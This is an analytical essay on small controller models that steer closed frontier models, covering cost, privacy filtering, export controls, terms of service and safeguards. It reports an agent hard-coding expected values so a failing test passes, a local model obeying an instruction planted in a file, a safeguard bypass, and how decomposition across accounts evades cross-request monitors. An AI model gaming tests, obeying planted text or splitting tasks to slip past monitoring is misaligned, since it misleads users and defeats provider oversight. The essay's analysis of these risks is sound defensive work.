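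Training used 45 task set-ups and 3,840 attempts, and took about twelve hours on eight GPUs. It cost $288 at the assumed rental price and made no API calls. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, excluding those used in training.

| Tasks | Small model before training | Small model after training | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks like those in training | 13.5 | 37.4 | 92.3 |
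| Tasks for a two-armed robot | 14.0 | 52.4 | 69.2 |
| Simple kitchen tasks | 52.2 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| Kitchen tasks with several stages | 12.5 | 19.4 | 39.4 |
| All | 18.8 | 44.1 | 69.8 |

The trained model also beat an untrained Qwen model with 27 billion weights, which completed 29.2 percent. Astra ran in a different agent program with different limits, so the last two columns are not a controlled comparison, but the gap is large. Astra cost an average of $0.74 per task with this interface, measured on tasks it solved with both this interface and an older one. Using Astra for all 3,840 training attempts would have cost at least $2,800, and probably more, because failed attempts tend to be longer.

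Before training, the small model typically wrote nine blocks of code at once, without waiting for the result of the first. Afterward, it wrote one block, read the result and decided what to do next. Astra already worked this way, so a controller that taught it to do so would add nothing. Si and colleagues didn't test the small model as an adviser to Astra. That test would have shown whether the small model had learned anything Astra lacked.

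On narrower tasks, a small model can match a frontier model by itself. Gibson and Elmalaha's *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* describes a model with 2 billion effective weights that checks content for violations of Airbnb's policy on pricing and payments. The model matched the quality of frontier models at about 1 percent of the cost and answered in under 100 milliseconds. The task allows only 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for a closed model to read a controller's advice and respond.

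Similarly, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* that a fine-tuned model beat frontier models at filtering financial documents for investors. Thinking Machines, which published this result, sells the fine-tuning service they used. In both cases the model only has to judge a text, and the companies had many labelled examples.

Small models are less reliable when they have to judge their own work. Mane gave local agents a programming task in which the honest result was a failed test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected value directly into the code. For work like this, a user still needs a separate check, which may mean paying for a frontier model anyway.

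### Keeping personal data away from the provider

A small model on the user's computer can remove personal data before the program calls the closed model. For a tax return, it could replace the filer's name, address and taxpayer number with placeholders, then restore them in the finished form. The closed model still needs the income and the children's ages, and an unusual combination of job, income and family might identify the filer.

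In Li and colleagues' experiments on personalisation, the provider received a summary instead of a person's full records. The researchers didn't measure how much private information remained in the summaries, and they warn that records and questions may contain sensitive details. Training also sends summaries to the provider many times, but the correct answers used for scoring can stay on the user's computer.

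Removing nearly all personal data may not be enough. If a filter catches each identifying detail with 99 percent probability and a document contains 50 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Ordinary training could make this worse, because rewarding a controller only for good answers also rewards it for passing on any private detail that improves them. The reward would need a penalty for disclosing private information.

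Text in the documents can also mislead the filter. When Mane planted a harmless instruction in a file, a local model followed it in 16 of 20 trials. An instruction in a document could likewise cause the controller to leave the personal data in. An ordinary program that searches the outgoing text for the user's known names and account numbers would not follow such an instruction, so it is a useful final check.

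## Who gains the power to extend a closed model?

Anyone who can pay for API calls and rent a few GPUs can now specialise a frontier model without its provider's help. The provider still decides who can call the model, what a call costs and what customers may do with the output.

### What a newcomer needs

Training a controller takes API access, a task that a program or another model can score, hardware for a small model, and money for API calls. These requirements are modest compared with those for training a frontier model. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on only 960 problems from public collections, using two GPUs and an estimated $1,200 in API calls.

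For a university group, calls to the closed model are probably the hardest part to pay for, because public benchmarks come with answers and many departments share some GPUs. A provider can influence which models academics learn to steer by giving out credits, as Google did for Asawa and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment.

A small firm may have the few thousand dollars needed to train a controller but no way to score the firm's work. An accounting firm has past tax returns with known results, so it can reward a controller for getting the tax right. But a firm that writes strategy papers has only its clients' opinions to use as scores, and far fewer of them than training requires.

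A state without a frontier laboratory can pay for the hardware, the API calls and experts to score the work. Its weak point is API access, which a foreign company can end by choice or because a foreign government orders it to.

### Does orchestration spread capability?

Sakana AI argues that if a small model can get more out of existing models by combining them, progress no longer depends only on the few organisations that can afford the largest training runs. Developers can add new models to the pool as they appear, and users can exclude a provider they don't trust without retraining anything. More speculatively, Sakana AI suggests that combining models this way could spread the benefits of frontier AI across more organisations and regions.

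The main objection is that someone still has to train the worker models. Fugu-Ultra scored, on average, only 1.5 points higher than whichever of three workers did best on each benchmark, so most of its ability came from models that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI trained. An orchestrator's developer gains bargaining power over each of these companies because it can send its requests elsewhere. But it still depends on them as a group, and its payments help fund their next models.

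Money also affects who benefits. Nielsen and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that relying on expensive models "might further exacerbate the economic divide and barriers posed by AI". Their results support the concern, since a user who could pay for GPT-5's full reasoning did better without an orchestrator than a user with the Conductor and a tight budget.

Orchestration can also make good results cheaper, as NVIDIA's Orchestrator-8B does. This helps users with little money, but richer users can download the same model and spend the savings on more calls. Everyone's results may therefore improve while the gap between richer and poorer users stays the same.

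### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly access to a frontier model can end. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for general use. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

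Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested the method and reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

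Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 remained available only to selected organisations.

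Export controls have covered software for decades, but Tech Policy Press points out that the rules were built for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas anyone can call an API from anywhere at any time. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked the department for its legal basis and criteria, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

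Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). If he is right, the department could act just as quickly again.

A customer who started training a controller for Fable 5 on its release day would have lost access to the closed model three days later. They could have moved the controller to Claude Opus 4.8 or another provider's model, but it would probably have been somewhat less useful there.

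### Fugu as protection against export controls

When Sakana AI invited beta testers in April 2026, it promoted Fugu's performance and the convenience of not having to manage several providers. By the June launch, it was also citing the controls on Anthropic's models as proof that access can "disappear overnight", and promising frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". It presented Fugu as a blueprint for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign companies.

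The promise holds for some disruptions. Fugu didn't call Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the June order did not interrupt it, and if one provider cuts Sakana AI off, Fugu can send the work to another. But all three workers that Sakana AI named at launch came from American companies. If each company had an independent 5 percent chance of cutting off Sakana AI in a given year, the chance of losing all three would be only 1 in 8,000. However, Sakana AI is a Japanese company, and a single US order could cut it off from all three at once. Fugu therefore reduced the risk from controls on one provider much more than the risk from controls on American models in general.

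The current version may be better protected. Sakana AI now describes Fugu-Ultra's workers as a swappable pool of open and specialised models, and says this protects customers from sudden cutoffs. Customers can't easily verify this, because the company doesn't reveal which models Fugu selects. They also have less control over the pool than the technical report suggested. Users of the basic Fugu can exclude particular models, but customers can't change the pools of Fugu-Ultra or the cheaper Fugu Max. Large customers with special requirements can ask for a separate arrangement.

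Sakana AI leaves Fable 5 out of Fugu-Ultra's pool, even though the model has been generally available since 1 July. The company doesn't explain why, but the reason could be cost, Anthropic's terms or a wish to avoid this kind of dependence.

Fugu offers no protection to customers in the European Union because they can't use it. As of early December 2026, Sakana AI doesn't serve the EU or the rest of the European Economic Area, and says it is working toward compliance with the EU's privacy law and other EU rules. Sakana AI's *API Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 28 September, also exclude the United Kingdom and Switzerland, bringing the total to 32 countries, and the company may block them by IP address. People in these countries can still train their own controller, or use NVIDIA's, with whichever models are available to them.

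### How a provider can limit a controller

Fugu's customers depend on Sakana AI much as Sakana AI depends on its suppliers. The company can close an account for any reason with 15 days' notice. It can also change its prices, and will on 5 January 2027. Until then, a customer of the basic Fugu pays the rate of the most expensive model involved. Afterward, every request with fewer than 272,000 tokens of context will cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, whichever model answers. Customers who excluded expensive models to save money may well pay more.

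Providers also limit controllers by withholding information such as token probabilities. OpenAI's rule on stored reasoning guards against copying, but it also affects honest customers' controllers. A change like this can suddenly make a controller less valuable, even when the model and its price stay the same.

If Anthropic had known each customer's nationality in June, it could have kept the models running for Americans and disconnected only foreigners. Better identity checks would therefore limit the damage from such an order, but they would also make one easier to impose, since the government would no longer have to cut off its own citizens to enforce it. They could make access less dependable for a university in Kenya or a ministry in Brazil.

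### Do the terms allow a controller's training?

Training a controller uses the closed model's output, so the provider's terms matter even if the user never copies the model. Sakana AI's unusually broad terms forbid customers from using the service or its content to develop any new machine learning model, so a customer could not train a controller to advise Fugu. This applies even to reinforcement learning with no example texts, because the reward would come from Fugu's answers. The terms also forbid using Fugu to develop a competing AI service.

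Sakana AI would have needed other companies' permission to train Fugu if those companies used the same clause, because the orchestrator learned from their models' scores. The restriction is also one-sided, since Sakana AI trains its own models on customers' inputs and outputs unless the customers opt out.

Another clause forbids customers from submitting personal information about themselves or anyone else. A customer would therefore have to remove the filer's name and other personal details from a tax return before sending it to Fugu.

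OpenAI and Anthropic have used narrower wording. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's, and Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to train competing models. Whether rules like these prohibit training a controller depends mainly on whether the controller competes with the model used in training it.

In Matryoshka Pilot, the controller first learned to imitate guidance written by OpenAI's GPT-4. But it would be difficult to call the controller a competitor to OpenAI in any ordinary sense. A model that plans household chores is hardly a substitute for GPT-4, and in these experiments it sent work to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI also charges for. The case might be different if the developer sold the controller as a general reasoning assistant.

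*ExecTune* is a less clear case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the strategies that the controller learned to imitate, and the controller then helped Claude 3.5 Haiku outscore Claude 3.5 Sonnet on school maths. A customer could therefore switch to the cheaper model, and Anthropic would earn less per problem but keep the customer. If the same controller advised an open-weight model instead, Anthropic could lose the customer and would have a stronger argument that the controller competes with it. Whether a controller competes may therefore depend on how people use it as well as how they trained it.

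The Advisor Models recipe uses the closed model's answers only to calculate the reward. A lawyer could argue that this still counts as using output to develop a model, but the method is further from copying because the controller never learns to reproduce the closed model's text.

A developer who wants to avoid the question can ask the provider for permission, or generate the examples with an open-weight model that has a suitable licence. Contracts generally bind only the parties to them, so someone who downloads a finished controller may not be bound by the terms its developer accepted, but they would still need to follow the terms of whichever closed model they use it with.

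### Open-weight models as a way out

A user who downloads an open-weight model can keep running it after its developer changes plans. The user also has access to everything that APIs withhold, so methods such as proxy-tuning become possible again. The main drawback is that the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones as of December 2026.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the benchmarks used. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at four months for the period from January to late May 2026. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares results on 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private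 questions.

One likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests. The private benchmarks may be the better guide for someone building a controller, because a company's own work is not on any public test.

Orchestration might make up part of open models' lag behind closed ones, since the Conductor, using only open models, beat a budget-limited Claude Sonnet 4. A user who can accept being a few months behind might therefore give up less performance than single-model benchmarks suggest, though the result doesn't show that a team of open models could match a current closed model running without a budget limit.

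Running the largest open models takes far more hardware than running a controller. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, they fill 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 H100 GPUs can hold, so in practice a user would need three eight-GPU machines. At $3 per GPU-hour, these cost about $52,000 a month, compared with $2,160 for the single GPU that a small controller needs. A ministry could afford this, but most university groups and small firms could not.

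Users can still pay a hosting company to run the model. They would again depend on an API, but not on a single provider, because several companies can host the same weights. If one raises its price or closes their account, they can move to another and keep the controller's full benefit, since the model is the same. Users who move from Claude to Gemini may lose some of that benefit because the models differ.

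A controller can also be useful with an open model. Most users could not retrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, even with permission, but they could train a small model to advise it, as Asawa and colleagues did with a much smaller open model.

The gap could also widen. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes one area where closed laboratories may pull ahead, possibly by training directly on user feedback. It also predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation. Such tasks are often numerous and easy to score, so they also suit a trained controller. Users with such work may therefore have the least reason to depend on a closed model. Users who need the strongest available model for new and difficult problems have fewer alternatives, and depend on companies such as Moonshot continuing to publish their weights.

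## What does a controller mean for a closed model's safeguards?

A controller can weaken safeguards that look for a harmful purpose in a single request, because the purpose may be clear only from the whole task, which stays on the user's side. It has less effect on safeguards that depend on what the closed model produces or on who the customer is. Providers combine several kinds of safeguard so that one may stop what another misses. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this "defence-in-depth".

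### What each layer can detect

The innermost layer of safeguards is the closed model's own training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results for single harmful requests in seven languages. Through the API, 94.7 percent of the answers were harmless with no system prompt, and 99.5 percent were harmless with the system prompt Anthropic uses on its own website.

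Filters check the conversation separately. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that works on the closed model's internal activity. Anything that appears to concern cybersecurity goes to a second language model, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

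Account monitoring covers many conversations and can continue after the model has answered. It depends on stored records, and Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Under tiered access, Anthropic also checks the customer before relaxing the filters.

| Layer | What it examines | What it can detect of a controller |
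|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The current conversation | Advice in the prompt, but not who wrote it |
| Filters | The conversation and, in some cases, the model's internal activity | The same advice and its effect on the answer |
| Account monitoring | Many conversations | Repeated or related requests |
| Tiered access | The customer's identity and intended work | Who is responsible for the account |

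No safeguard layer gives the provider access to the controller's weights, its instructions or the reward used to train it. The provider also never receives the advice that the controller considered and rejected.

### A request is only part of a task

Most safeguards evaluate requests, but harm often depends on what someone does with several answers. Suppose a provider receives three requests for ordinary technical help, each from a different account. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers on their own computer, and the provider's records could be identical in both cases. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor can tell the two cases apart from those records alone, however well it interprets each request.

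A controller makes this a more practical concern because it may be built to divide a task and combine the results. Orchestrators built for legitimate use, such as the Conductor, routinely do this. Research, including outside tests that Anthropic commissioned, has found combinations of models that can do harmful work the safeguarded model alone would refuse.

Over many questions, training may also teach the controller to avoid wording that leads to refusals, even if nobody intended this. Advice that leads to a refusal earns a reward of 0, the same as advice that leads to a wrong answer, so both become less likely.

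A controller that learns to avoid refusals can help honest users when safeguards block legitimate questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Fable 5's safeguards reduced its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 percent. A controller trained on such questions would be strongly rewarded for avoiding false alarms, but the reward does not distinguish justified refusals from mistaken ones.

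Developers can remove this incentive by leaving refused attempts out of the training calculation. They would also need to leave out attempts answered by a weaker fallback model, since its lower score would otherwise count against the controller's advice. The provider can't check whether they do this.

### Reasons the added risk may be limited

Filters apply to a prompt whether a person or a controller model wrote it. If a task requires the closed model to produce plainly dangerous material, a filter on its output can block the answer even if the request looked harmless. In Anthropic's own coverage test, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters flagged essentially all the harmful examples.

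In the outside tests, the security company Gray Swan used something close to a hostile controller, an automated attacker it had trained on many ways of getting around safeguards. The attacker obtained useful information for 2 of 100 queries that could serve good or bad ends, and for none of 100 harmful ones. With only 100 harmful queries, the true rate for such queries could still be as high as about 3 percent. The test also didn't measure what an attacker could do after long training on Fable 5.1 itself.

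Providers can also update a filter once they know about a weakness. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after the June export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that, in over 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique that led to the controls. That figure covers a single known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks unknown ones.

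A provider could also easily spot the training of a controller in an account's records. In the 32,000-call example, the closed model receives each input 160 times, with slightly different advice. Many honest developers would produce the same pattern, so it justifies looking at the content of the requests but not closing the account. Only the provider whose model was used in training can see the pattern, and a finished controller may need just one call per task.

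Someone with harmful intentions may find an open-weight model easier to use than a closed one, because they can remove its safeguards and no provider keeps records when it runs on their own machines. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that misuse is especially hard to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank. Such a person would then have reason to use a closed model only for tasks that open models can't yet do. Because open models are less than a year behind, safeguards on any particular level of ability may mainly delay misuse. This delay matters most for the strongest models, where providers have the strictest filters.

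Anthropic makes a related argument about the combinations its testers found. It expects that less capable models would produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would mean the closed model contributed little. Running the weaker model alone would test this expectation, just as it would with an honest controller. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes measuring the closed model's contribution directly, along with how easily a provider could detect the misuse.

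### Monitoring across requests and accounts

A monitor that examines one conversation at a time works well when all the evidence is in that conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a monitor caught essentially all misuse of this kind, with false alarms in 5 percent of harmless sessions. When the misuse was spread over many accounts, the monitor caught only about a fifth of it at modest false-alarm rates.

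A 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a large service. A million harmless sessions would produce 50,000 false alarms. If there were also 100 harmful sessions, only about one alarm in 500 would be correct. A first check that takes little compute therefore makes more sense for choosing which sessions to examine next than for blocking users.

Brown and colleagues' own monitor works this way:

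1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. A program converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. If the request is suspicious, or several moderately suspicious conversations collect in its group, a language model reads the most relevant ones together.
4. That model decides whether they appear to belong to one harmful project.

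The new monitor detected spread-out misuse about 30 percent earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay for about 99 percent of requests. It also caught some ordinary attempts to get around safeguards, because people reused similar wording across accounts.

These results are promising, but the simulated traffic contained at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Real services have a much larger share of harmless traffic, and the monitor's advantage shrank as that share grew. Brown and colleagues also counted a harmful project as caught once the monitor blocked any of its requests. In practice, the provider would still have to find and stop the related accounts.

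Another approach is to keep an inventory for each customer. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, start from expert-written lists of the components that different kinds of harmful project require. After each session, their program marks any component the customer obtained. It never removes a mark, and it flags the customer once a set fraction of any list is complete. With a list of eight components and a threshold of 75 percent, it flags the customer at the sixth component.

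If 3 of a customer's 300 sessions are suspicious, the inventory keeps all three marks, while an average score would hardly change. Repeating a request adds no new mark, so it can't distort the result. The method also doesn't rely on customers' stated reasons, which are easy to invent.

Its main limit is that it follows a single user ID, and Isak and Dressman assume that the customer doesn't spread the work over several accounts. The lists also cover only known kinds of project. Permanent marks could cause problems for honest security companies, since years of legitimate work might complete a list.

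*TwinGate* (2026) groups requests by their apparent intent to avoid relying on account information. But it may treat harmless requests as part of a harmful project because they are about the same subject.

Sun and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt that better software alone can solve the problem. They tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each policy to wrongly block at most 1 percent of those requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. Within these limits, none reliably stopped the misuse.

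Sun and colleagues show mathematically why account histories matter. If honest customers who need this kind of help keep returning under recognisable accounts, a provider can be more careful with newcomers. If many honest customers are also newcomers, that caution blocks them too. Repeated attempts remove even the advantage of recognisable accounts. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need something beyond the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones or control over how customers use the answers.

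Rate limits help make misuse harder by reducing the number of attempts, although they don't detect it. According to the International AI Safety Report, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time in tests that allowed ten attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 6.7 percent chance, and the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds would be about 19 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures, but fewer attempts also give them fewer failures to learn from.

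With a limit of 500 calls a day, the 32,000-call training example would take 64 days. The limit would delay an honest developer just as much, and someone with ten accounts that the provider hasn't linked could finish in about a week. Rate limits therefore work much better when the provider knows which accounts belong to the same user.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Access to a model can depend on who the customer is, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Like the June versions, they share one underlying model, and only Fable is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

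Fable blocks most biology research, as well as high-risk cybersecurity tasks such as testing a company's defences by attacking them. Opus 5 then answers the biology requests and Opus 4.8 the cybersecurity requests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). A controller trained for Fable could therefore end up steering a different model whenever Fable blocks a request.

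Anthropic divided its cybersecurity programme into three tiers in October. The generally available models block most cybersecurity work because the same skills help defenders and attackers, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) puts it. The Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) describes the tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply.
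- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. Only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized Access** is the highest tier.

Customers in higher tiers face fewer blocks but stricter checks on their identity and security. Anthropic also requires them to let it keep their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters.

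Verification gives the provider some of what Sun and colleagues found missing. The provider knows who is responsible for an account and can compare its use with the work the customer described. It still can't inspect the customer's controller, and someone could steal or lend an approved account. By 15 December 2026, customers with Defense Access must adopt a login method that resists phishing and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs send with their requests. A team that runs a controller in this tier will presumably need another way to connect it to the model.

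Strict filters for everyone else can lower performance on tasks unrelated to what they are meant to block. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the weights were the same and the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. False alarms also give honest developers a reason to train controllers that avoid them, so reducing them may help the safeguards as well as the customers.

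Anthropic has been reducing how often its safeguards intervene. An August update reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Fewer blocks could also mean that a filter misses more misuse. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, but the size of the reduction can't confirm that.

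Claude Security offers a third kind of access. It uses Mythos to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, and Claude Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. Because Anthropic designs the software around the model, it knows much more about the purpose of each request than it would if a customer's controller were directing the model, but the customer has less flexibility.

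### Controllers that protect

The same designs can make a closed model safer. In Anthropic's filters, smaller detectors and models already decide whether a large model's answer reaches the user. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 mini monitored the stronger GPT-5.2.

Customers can add their own protection with a system prompt. With Fable 5.1, adding the website's system prompt reduced the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 5.3 to 0.5 percent. It also caused the model to decline 0.34 percent of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with none through the API. API customers don't get this prompt automatically, so they have to write their own.

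A controller could add such instructions only when a request needs them, which might avoid some unnecessary refusals. It may also have information that the provider lacks. For example, a hospital's controller could check whether a question about a dangerous dose came from a pharmacist's account or the public website. A controller's reward would have to penalize unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals separately, because a controller trained only to prevent unsafe answers could block everything.

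A controller protects a company from mistakes and from misuse by its own customers. It does not protect against the company itself, which can switch the controller off or retrain it. The controller may also be easier to mislead than the closed model, as the local model was when it followed an instruction planted in a file. For actions such as sending money or deleting records, a fixed rule requiring human approval is more reliable than a small model's decision.

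### When several providers share one task

An orchestration service such as Sakana Fugu can send parts of a task to models from different companies. Each company's filters still check the part it receives, but its account records cover only that part. Even perfect monitoring by each company may therefore not reveal the purpose of the whole task.

These services can also cause false alarms, because a provider may receive requests from thousands of customers through one account. Suppose a harmful project needs ten components, and one customer in 1,000 has a legitimate need for each, independently of the others. An honest customer would almost never need all ten, but a service with 5,000 customers would have a 93 percent chance of requesting every component at least once. An inventory like Magnet's would then flag the service, even though no customer had done anything wrong.

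The service could prevent this by sending each provider a stable code for each customer, without the customer's name, so that the provider could monitor customers separately. The service also receives the complete task and all the workers' answers, so it is in the best position to keep an inventory across providers. Its own safeguards are therefore as important as the providers'.

No such company exists when users run the orchestrator themselves, as they can with NVIDIA's Orchestrator-8B, and the complete task stays on the user's machine. Providers could warn one another about suspicious customers, but they would have to match accounts across companies and share information about people who may be innocent. Verifying customers' identities would make the matching easier but further reduce their privacy.

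## Do risk evaluations and laws count capability added from outside?

Providers' risk evaluations partly account for what outsiders might add to a model, but no one has to repeat them when a new controller is built. Laws in the EU, California and New York place most duties on severe risks on the company that trained the closed model. A firm can therefore combine several closed models into a system that none of their developers has tested, and the firm may not have to test it either.

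Before releasing a model, a provider checks whether it can do certain dangerous things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. The check is informative only if the testers get about as much out of the model as later users will. Researchers use the word *elicitation* for getting a model to show what it can do, through good prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. The elicitation gap is

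best result a later user can get − result the testers got.

A controller trained after release can raise a model's score above what its provider measured. Suppose a provider treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least 60 percent of a set of test tasks. Its testers reach 45 percent, so the provider releases the model with ordinary safeguards. A user then trains a controller that adds 18 points, about as much as one added for GPT-5.2 on tax returns. The model and controller together complete 63 percent of the tasks, although the provider hasn't changed the model's weights and has no new model to test.

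The tax result came from 25 harmless cases, so it doesn't show how much a controller would add to a dangerous ability. Training a controller requires scoring thousands of attempts. A program can often check a computer security task within minutes, while a laboratory experiment may take days. The capability a controller adds is therefore likely to grow faster in cybersecurity than in biology.

Testers can account for some controllers without building them. To estimate the most a controller could gain by picking among eight answers, they can run the model eight times on each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. They can do the same for a router by counting a task as solved if any of several companies' models succeeds. They can't set a similar limit for a controller that advises the model, because its advice can add information the testers didn't have.

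### Improvements without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave an early estimate of how much testers might miss. They reviewed fourteen techniques for improving a finished model, including tools, better prompts, scaffolds (the program logic around a model) and ways of choosing among several answers. To compare techniques tested on different benchmarks, they converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*:

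1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance with the technique.
2. Estimate the computation C′ that would produce a model with the same performance without the technique.
3. Divide C′ by C.

A model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those benchmarks the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

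Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. One was in effect a controller, a trained verifier that rated 100 candidate solutions and submitted the best. It had a gain of more than 26 on a maths benchmark. Training the verifier took about 0.05 percent of the computation used to train the original model, but each answer then took 200 times as much computation to produce.

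The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For GPT-4, which took an estimated $50 million in computation to train, 1 percent is $500,000 and 0.01 percent is $5,000. The Conductor's training calls, at an estimated $1,200, would cost less than either.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that providers might need a "safety buffer", with protective measures that start at a level of ability below the one known to be dangerous, though they ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. A large gain on one benchmark also doesn't make a model better at everything, the way more training usually does.

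More recent work focuses on how researchers report their tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities describes only one test configuration unless it also specifies how the testers elicited those abilities. The paper cites Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, which had observed that models often fail a task without tools or scaffolds and succeed with them. The controller experiments of 2025 and 2026 measured the same kind of gap, but on tasks such as tax returns and software repairs.

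An untested combination isn't necessarily dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden ability exists. These gaps can still weaken protection, because a provider may rely on a safeguard it never tested with the tools and permissions its customers use.

### What the providers' frameworks require

The largest providers publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's has moved from fixed numbers toward case-by-case judgment, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first version, from 2023, called for using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the tested model and a dangerous level. That buffer may have been too small, because many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had compute-equivalent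 gains well above six in their own domains. The buffer and the compute-equivalent gain both roughly measure increases in the scale of training.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", explaining that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to support a precise buffer. It also decided to repeat its full evaluation after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", or sooner if a model's effective training compute had grown fourfold. The six-month rule came closest to covering controllers, since it applied even if the underlying model stayed the same.

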